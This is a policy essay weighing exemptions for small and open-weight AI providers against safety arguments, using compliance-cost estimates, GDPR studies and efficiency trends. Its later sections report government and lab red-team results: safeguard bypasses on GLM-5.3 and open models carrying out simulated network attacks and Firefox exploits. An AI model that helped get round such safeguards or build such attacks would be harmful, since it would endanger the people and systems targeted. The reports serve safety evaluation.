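The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and a group of technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls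 are due by the end of January 2027.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside audits, among other duties, but neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires them. Six of the richest companies in the industry have committed to such audits under the Accord, with no statutory penalty for withdrawing. The Accord has no threshold for compute, cost or revenue. A start-up with an equally capable model has made no such commitment, and neither have Microsoft and Amazon, which also train general-purpose models and could easily afford an auditor.

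## The competitiveness case for exemption

California's legislators gave small frontier developers lighter duties because they did not want to burden companies behind the frontier. France, Germany and Italy pressed for light rules in 2023 partly because they wanted European rivals to the American laboratories. The argument for going further and exempting small and open providers has four premises:

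1. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget.
2. Fixed costs push small companies out of the market or stop them from entering it.
3. Small and open providers bring competition, and make their customers less dependent on a few large suppliers.
4. An exemption secures these benefits better than helping the same providers to comply.

The argument depends on all four claims. A legislature that accepts the first three still has no reason to exempt anyone if a grant would work as well.

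### What compliance costs

The most widely quoted figures come from a study of high-risk applications, not general-purpose models. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated for the European Commission what the AI Act would cost as first proposed, by adding up the time a company's staff would spend on each new duty. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, restated the main results in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It reported that a company with no quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Compliance could add as much as 17% to the cost of an AI system, but only for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements.

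CEPS restated these results because it thought another think tank had misused them. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), which is affiliated with ITIF, had estimated from the same study that the Act would cost Europe's economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It also put the cost to a small business with one high-risk product at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that the Center seemed to have reached €30 billion by applying the 17% upper bound to all AI investment, although the study had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. It thought the €400,000 figure was the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. Yew and colleagues' estimates of €400,000 and 17%, which they apply to models as well as systems, look like the same two numbers. They are little help in estimating the cost of evaluating a general-purpose model.

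The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) does estimate that cost. The non-profit interviewed staff at leading AI companies and evaluation organisations, and used published details of how OpenAI tested GPT-4 and what certification costs in industries such as cars and medical devices. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, its estimate has three parts:

- **Internal evaluation, about €480,000.** Five extra people work for four months at San Francisco salaries.
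- **External evaluation, about €138,000.** Outside experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day and their organisation charges a flat €30,000, while some of the provider's own staff spend a month supporting them. The estimate then multiplies the total by 1.5, on the assumption that half of all such models fail the first time and need a second evaluation.
- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.**

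The total is a little under €1 million. The table gives the equivalent figures for other models and, for comparison, the price of renting H100 chips for the training run at $2 an hour, the rate used in the SB 1047 example.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Total investment in the model | Compliance as a share of the total | Chip rental for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% | $1.1 million |
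| 10²⁵ FLOP | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% | $11 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% | $112 million |

Training compute grows a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, while the cost of compliance grows by only about 70%, as a mostly fixed cost would. But this pattern results from assumptions in The Future Society's calculation, which gives every model the same documentation cost and lengthens the internal evaluation by a third for each tenfold increase in compute.

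The low percentages depend on what the total includes. The Future Society counted €41 million in pay plus the cost of buying all the chips and networking equipment, because cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent out for such a training run. A start-up that rented 2,000 H100s for four months would pay about €10 million for the chips and, if it employed 40 people at €200,000 each, another €8 million in salaries for the year. Compliance would add about 5% to that budget, more than ten times the share in the table. That is a noticeable cost, though it would rarely decide whether a company could afford to train the model.

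The estimate also covers Article 28b of the European Parliament's 2023 draft rather than the text the EU adopted. The Future Society chose it because it was the strictest version under negotiation. The calculation has no separate item for protecting the model's parameters from theft, which the Code of Practice requires. A small company without a security department could spend more on this protection than on evaluation.

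In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy until 2024, estimated that a large company would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to comply with the Code's systemic-risk provisions. He allowed that the number might be higher, but not several dozen. His estimate excluded a target that tied the hours engineers spent drawing out a model's dangerous abilities to 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project. He thought this target would force companies to nearly double their engineering staff or cut back other work. The final Code has no such target.

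At the salaries in the Future Society's estimate, Brundage's three employees would cost about €825,000 a year, so the two estimates roughly agree. Hiring three people would increase the headcount of a 40-person company by 7.5%, but that of a 100,000-person company by only 0.003%.

A small newcomer would probably need more than three. Brundage assumed that the company was already assessing and reducing major risks, as most large developers had promised to do. The Future Society likewise believed that every affected company already had a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and added its five evaluators to that team. A start-up training its first large model might have no red team, and would have to do work that neither estimate includes.

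None of these figures deserves much confidence. An article published by AEI, an American think tank, calls estimates of what AI rules cost "notoriously unreliable". It instead used three chatbots, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate how many hours complying with two American rules would take. The estimates for the EU also tend to match their publishers' views. The Center for Data Innovation, which had criticised the Act, estimated a very high cost, while The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, found the cost "negligible".

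The fixed-cost premise is probably strongest for models that are too small for the heavier duties. Training a model with 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for the EU's lower level of duties, takes about 56,000 chip-hours, or $112,000 at $2 an hour. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as reported by The Future Society, estimated that technical documentation for a high-risk application would cost €20,000 to €30,000. If documenting a small general-purpose model cost the same, it would add roughly a quarter to the training bill. For a model trained with a hundred times the compute, it would add about a quarter of 1%.

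### Do fixed costs push small companies out?

The Commission could not enforce the model duties until August 2026, so the best evidence on this comes from older laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the closest comparison because it placed similar duties on technology companies of almost every size.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and vendor concentration rose by 17%, measured by the sum of the vendors' squared market shares. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the others.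 The overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the GDPR's effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinised most.

The effect on mobile apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019, and found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps then fell by half. The paper also models how developers decide to launch apps and how users choose between them. In this model, the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Many of the lost apps would have had few users, but developers can't tell in advance which ideas will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also eliminates some that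 would have become popular.

These results apply best to small, free models. Many apps come from individuals or very small companies and earn almost nothing, so a compliance bill of a few thousand euros can make them withdraw. A three-person team that publishes a model trained with 10²³ FLOP is in a similar position. But the start-up that rents 2,000 chips plans to spend €18 million, and compliance raises that to €19 million. It would give up only if it expected the model to earn between €18 million and €19 million.

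An exemption may also not solve the problem found in the website study. The small vendors lost business because websites dropped them, not necessarily because they couldn't afford to comply. Websites share legal responsibility for what happens to their visitors' data, so some may have preferred well-known vendors. An exemption would not have reassured those websites, and it might have made small vendors look riskier.

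Both studies measured the GDPR's costs but not its privacy benefits, so neither could show that the law should have exempted anyone under the cost-benefit test.

Economists have also studied laws that do exempt small companies. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. It must then, for example, set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined data on French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found that an unusually large number stopped growing just short of 50 employees. From this pattern, they estimated that the laws cost companies as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Their main estimate of the resulting loss to the French economy was 3.4% of GDP. The loss would have been 1.3% if wages could fall freely,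 because companies would then have cut pay instead of jobs.

Supporters of exemptions can cite this study as evidence that the duties were expensive. But the study is also evidence that an exemption can discourage growth, because French companies stayed below 50 employees to remain exempt. And the cost that best fits the data rises with each worker, unlike the fixed cost in the competitiveness argument.

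An AI exemption for SMEs would create a similar incentive to stay below 250 employees. It might do less damage than the French rules, because an AI company can expand by renting more chips instead of hiring. For the same reason, a company could keep its exemption while training ever larger models.

The price of computing limited how many companies could train large models long before the Act's model duties began. In December 2023, The Future Society counted ten models worldwide trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, from six companies. Only two exceeded 10²⁵, and one of those was unconfirmed. Computing is now cheaper, so more companies can afford to train such models, but for a small company training still costs many times the estimated cost of compliance.

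### What small and open providers add

In July 2026, American technology companies feared that the Trump administration would restrict open-weight models, partly because of the growing popularity of Chinese ones (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). They responded with an open letter on 24 July.

The letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open-weight models let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying a leading developer's prices for every task. It adds that the models increase competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and that customers who run a model themselves are less likely to be locked into one supplier. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks",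 since developers lose control of the weights once they are released, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) shows that the letter first appeared with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM as well as Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August it had more than 270, with Amazon, Google, OpenAI and many start-ups among the additions. Some of the largest signatories would profit from wider use of open models, whoever develops them. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. This commercial interest doesn't refute their arguments, but those arguments concern openness and would apply equally to a model from a company of 100,000 people.

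The letter's signatories ask for less than an exemption. They want the government to help by giving start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and by investing in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They also want it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but someone could sign the letter because they oppose a ban on publishing weights and still support a duty to test a model before publishing it.

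Four months later, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into why American companies use Chinese open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation concentrated on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) attributes the trend to the models' low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. It also finds that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the same price and quality.

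The companies use these models extensively. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, which also signed the July letter, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

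Three companies are a small sample, but they are good evidence that open models compete with closed ones, because all three are large businesses that could have bought American models and chose open ones instead.

The evidence on whether open weights make companies independent of their suppliers is mixed. A Chinese developer can't switch off a copy of its model that Airbnb runs on its own servers. But DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models, part of a larger system, would take six months. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that needs the next version therefore still depends on its supplier, although open weights give it time to find another.

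None of this shows that the competition comes from small providers. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with the support of state investment funds and subsidised computing power, and that major developers harvested the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. A small American company would struggle to match the resulting prices even if it had no regulatory duties.

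Compliance costs also probably don't explain the lack of an American alternative. Small American developers have few duties under state law and none under a general federal one, so an exemption would relieve them of little. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation into whether American companies had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairs responded by proposing a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt.

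An exemption could achieve more in the EU, where small providers have more duties that it could remove. But European law applies to providers wherever they are based, so an exemption meant to help European developers would also help their foreign competitors. Alibaba, for example, has released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and it can claim the same open-source exemption as a start-up in Paris for any of them that does not pose systemic risk.

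### Exemption or help

The best argument for exempting small providers rather than assisting them is that an exemption saves time as well as money. The Future Society estimates that internally evaluating a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP takes four months. A grant would pay for the evaluators but would not make them work faster, and a rival might release a better model before they finished. Large providers have to wait too, but they have other products to sell in the meantime, while a start-up may have only one model and enough cash for a few months. Both can shorten the delay by starting the evaluation during training.

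An exemption is also more certain than help under the Code, which is at the AI Office's discretion. Investors might not lend against a grant that may never arrive. A company that clearly qualifies for an exemption can plan on it from the start.

How much this matters depends on how many small companies train such models. If five SMEs joined the 5 to 15 well-funded providers that the Code's chairs expected, exempting all five would save them about €5 million in total, at the Future Society's figure of roughly €1 million a model. Paying that amount instead would be a minor expense for the EU. A laboratory of 40 people with €1 billion in the bank needs neither an exemption nor a grant, but the start-up with an €18 million budget might need one of them. Such start-ups will become more common if computing keeps getting cheaper.

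An exemption may hurt small companies that build on other companies' models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, made this argument during the 2023 negotiations. If the law places no obligations on the company that trained a model, the companies that build on it have to find out for themselves how it behaves and whether it is fit for their products. The Future Society reported a similar concern among start-ups and SMEs that unpredictable models could hold back innovation in the products built on them.

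Suppose an exemption saves a provider the €360,000 that The Future Society allows for documentation and quality management, and each company building on the model then spends €20,000 on tests to replace the missing information. With more than 18 such companies, the exemption would cost more than it saves. It would also shift the cost to companies that might be smaller than the provider.

Teichmann (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from legal principles. He would divide duties according to who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits and who is capable of acting, and he concludes that companies that train foundation models should carry the upstream duties of transparency and safety. If capability means having the staff and money to comply, a small provider that lacks them could be given help rather than leniency. A downstream company, however, cannot easily acquire control over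 how somebody else trained a model.

The burden-shifting argument has limits. The Alliance was mainly concerned about dominant models, whose providers have thousands of business customers and little reason to answer their questions. A small provider has fewer customers and needs each of them, so a buyer is more likely to get the information by asking for it in the contract. The argument also applies better to documentation than to safety testing. A company that makes recruitment software would not usually test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so if the law exempted the provider from that evaluation, probably nobody would do it.

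Common rules might also help small providers by making customers trust them, as France, Germany and Italy argued in 2023. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a more recent open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argue that strict enforcement would benefit European companies more broadly. They want the Commission to use all its powers over model providers, including fines and removal from the market, and to verify what providers report about their computing power and test results.

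That is plausible for companies that buy models, since most leading providers are American and European customers can do little to check what those providers report. The benefit to a small European provider is less clear, because it would also have to comply and would gain only if customers valued its compliance enough to choose its model or pay more for it.

The evidence on what customers value is mixed. After the GDPR took effect, websites were quicker to drop small vendors, which is consistent with buyers avoiding suppliers they are unsure about. But Airbnb and DoorDash adopted models from Chinese developers with whom they had no commercial agreement. Both companies have engineers who can test a model. A hospital or a small accountancy firm usually has no such engineers, and might reasonably prefer a provider that has to meet the same standard as Google.

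An exempt provider could still win over such customers by complying voluntarily. It could sign the Code, pay for an outside evaluation and publish the results. Other small providers might skip these steps to save money, so customers would have to find out which ones had complied, and the hospital would need someone who could tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one.

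## The safety case against exemption

People who oppose exemptions argue that a small company can build a model as dangerous as a large company's, and that the law should then treat the two companies alike. They make four claims:

1. The harm a model can do depends on its capabilities and on how far it spreads, whatever the size of its provider.
2. Dangerous capabilities keep getting cheaper, so small companies will acquire them.
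3. A provider cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. The duties that an exemption lifts would have reduced the harm.

Even if a model is dangerous, cheap to train and impossible to recall, a duty on its provider can be useless. For example, if testing never changes what the provider releases, exempting the provider from testing does no harm.

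### Small companies with capable models

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, objected to the draft Code's promise to take account of a provider's size. "What matters is the scale of the harms, not the provider," she wrote, adding that nobody should start a project without the resources to handle its liabilities. She also argued that a lack of expertise doesn't justify asking less of a provider, since the provider can fix that. She pointed out that a company may have gone bankrupt long before people work out how to misuse its code, a particular problem with start-ups, which often fail.

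Taken literally, Bryson's rule about liabilities would stop all but the largest companies, because few developers could pay for a disaster that caused €100 billion of harm. But she also wants duties to be proportionate to risk, so her position allows light duties for weak models from companies of any size. Bradford's economic argument leads to the same conclusion.

The Chinese developer Z.ai shows that a company with low revenue can build a highly capable model. Its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which the fuller duties begin in California and New York. Revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and another doubling would still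 leave the company less than halfway to that threshold. Its turnover was also low enough for it to qualify as a small mid-cap in the EU, if it had fewer than 750 staff. Yet investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could easily have paid for an evaluation.

Z.ai is only one company, and most small companies train weak models or none at all. Exempting companies below a size limit would therefore be reasonable in most cases, but it would also exempt the few that matter most for safety.

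A company's size doesn't determine how far its model spreads. A small company that keeps its model on its own servers may have few users, which limits the harm, but anyone can download an open-weight model. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, bases its heaviest duties on reach, starting at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small company that passes that mark also loses its exemptions from other platform duties.

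Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They worry that a compute threshold misses smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catches large models that few institutions depend on. They also ask why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. Adopting their view would bring more small companies under the law. However, a user count like the Digital Services Act's is hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody knows how many copies are running.

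### The falling cost of capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, through better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. Researchers call this progress in algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, then after t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. Suppose it halves every eight months. Two years contain three halvings, so a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.25 × 10²⁴. A company could then match a model that was in the AI Act's upper level while staying well below the threshold itself. At $2 per chip-hour, its chips would cost about $1.4 million instead of $11 million, and the 2,000 chips that needed four months would finish in about two weeks. After nearly four and a half years, the company would need less than 10²³ FLOP, the mark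 below which the Commission does not normally treat a model as general-purpose at all.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study by researchers at MIT and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the two ends of that range, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take 3.6 × 10²³ or 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, both below the threshold.

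Newer models give a rough check on that estimate. The table uses training-compute estimates and scores from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains how to put results from different tests on a single scale in this way. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart on the index.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above the EU's 10²⁵ line? |
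|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute less than three years later. If it had only equalled GPT-4, the compute needed for that level of performance would have halved every 14 months. It scored 20 points higher, so the real rate must be faster. The table cannot give an exact rate, because some companies are more efficient than others. DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute three months later, which is too soon for general progress to explain. A halving every eight months is still a reasonable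 central estimate, and the real rate may be faster.

The EU's threshold already catches GPT-4, a model from 2023, but misses Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if it matches the most advanced models, and that standard rises every year. A rising standard makes sense for dangers that defenders learn to handle, but less sense for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because that model can still do so after a better one appears.

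Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They copy solutions that the stronger model's developer has already paid to find. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The memorandum also described legitimate distillation as important to the industry.

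Distillation may not copy every capability equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, was much weaker than the best American models at attacking software. That would fit with the safeguards on closed models, because a model that refuses to write attacks produces few examples for another model to learn from.

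A third saving comes from using more computing when somebody runs the model. A user can let it reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 22 attempts would cost roughly $1,000 or $26. Training thresholds don't count this computing, because the user pays for it after release.

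A developer can also improve an existing model by giving it more practice at one skill, without training a new base model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier. Z.ai had the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

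### How far open models lag behind

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's measurements of this gap since 2025, and the two governments have made others. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of these, by CAISI, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the most recent figure for hacking.

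| Measured by | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | May 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
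| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures do not show a clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figures are probably more accurate.

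The graphics-card figure matters most for how far a capability can spread, because the card cost under $2,500 and its owner can run a model without using a cloud company or leaving a record with one. However, Epoch AI warned that small models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than a year.

These measurements concern open models, whose makers include Alibaba as well as much smaller companies. They show how soon a capability becomes available to everyone, including a start-up that wants to build on it, but not how soon a start-up could train such a model itself.

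### Tests of open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. As AISI explains, a developer loses these options for good when it publishes the weights. People can copy the model, pass it on and run it where nobody monitors it. They can also remove its safeguards, often easily.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible whether the developer is a large company or a start-up, but a start-up that keeps its weights private retains all its controls. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to impose duties for capable open models, and it has no bearing on small companies with closed models.

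How much the safety case against exemption matters depends on what the models can do. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. The 2026 tests focused on hacking and found considerably more cause for concern.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Safeguards hardly interfered with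 either test.

The two governments tested Kimi K3 together the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

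Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. By the arithmetic above, an attacker who could pay for 22 attempts would probably succeed if nobody noticed the failures. Success would be harder in practice, because the simulation has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

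The joint tests compared Kimi K3 with American models with their outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare capability, but it understates how useful an open model is to a criminal, who can use the American models only with those safeguards on.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards separately. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models, although CAISI noted that this resistance matters little once people run the model themselves.

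Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

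Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are unsafe. But independent testers at the security company Irregular also found the model capable. GLM-5.3 completed three of their 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

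The most realistic test used current versions of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes fixes for security flaws before the updates reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack that would work in that gap. The model never refused, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The resulting web page could have stolen files from anyone who visited it.

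The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparation. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in all, and about as much on Chrome, where it failed. The Firefox attacks also relied on a second flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Even so, an open model did work in the test that previously took considerable skill and time.

### Whether the duties would help

Safety duties on providers of open-weight models are useful almost entirely before release. After release, incident reports can still warn other people, but the provider cannot withdraw the copies, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless. The duties that matter most are to test the model with its safeguards removed, and to change or postpone the release if the results are bad.

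Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a provider's own tests can affect a release, but it also shows the limits of leaving the decision to the provider. Much of what the company added was screening and monitoring, which work only on Z.ai's servers and could not protect the published model. Under Article 55 and the Code, a provider would have to judge the risk of the model that people can download, which might have led Z.ai to wait longer or publish a weaker version.

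There is less evidence for this fourth claim than for the others. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to know whether they will change any release. The claim is also much weaker in California and New York, where even large developers have no legal duty to hold back a dangerous model. Publishing test summaries prevents harm only if somebody acts on them.

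A duty must also apply to the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, and the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6 × P × D, multiplies the parameters in use (P) by the number of training tokens (D). Kimi K3 would therefore pass the EU's compute threshold with about 16 trillion training tokens, and California's with about 160 trillion. Recent developers have used tens of trillions, so it is probably above the EU's threshold and below California's. If so, California's law does not apply to it, whatever its developer's revenue. The results partly support the warning Newsom gave when he vetoed SB 1047, that models below the threshold could be dangerous.

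### The marginal-risk objection

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known argument against assuming that open models are dangerous, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that what matters is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and other models. In symbols:

Marginal risk = P(harm with the model) − P(harm without it)

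"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" recommends that researchers specify the threat, assess the existing risk and defences, and only then measure how much risk an open model adds and how easily people could defend against it. Most of the studies it reviews skipped some of these steps. The paper concludes that the evidence was insufficient to establish this marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This lack of evidence doesn't imply that the risk is small.

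The objection fits the cost-benefit test for exemptions, because keeping one model from criminals hardly lowers the probability of a disaster if they can get the same help elsewhere. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) supports the objection, pointing out that researchers can already find, without models like Mythos, many of the bugs that such models find.

One reply is that models have changed more than the alternatives they are compared with. In 2024 a sceptic could compare an open model's advice with a web search and find little difference. But a web search cannot carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. Skilled people can, but they are scarcer and more expensive than $1,000 of computing. The objection therefore gets weaker as models move from giving advice to carrying out tasks.

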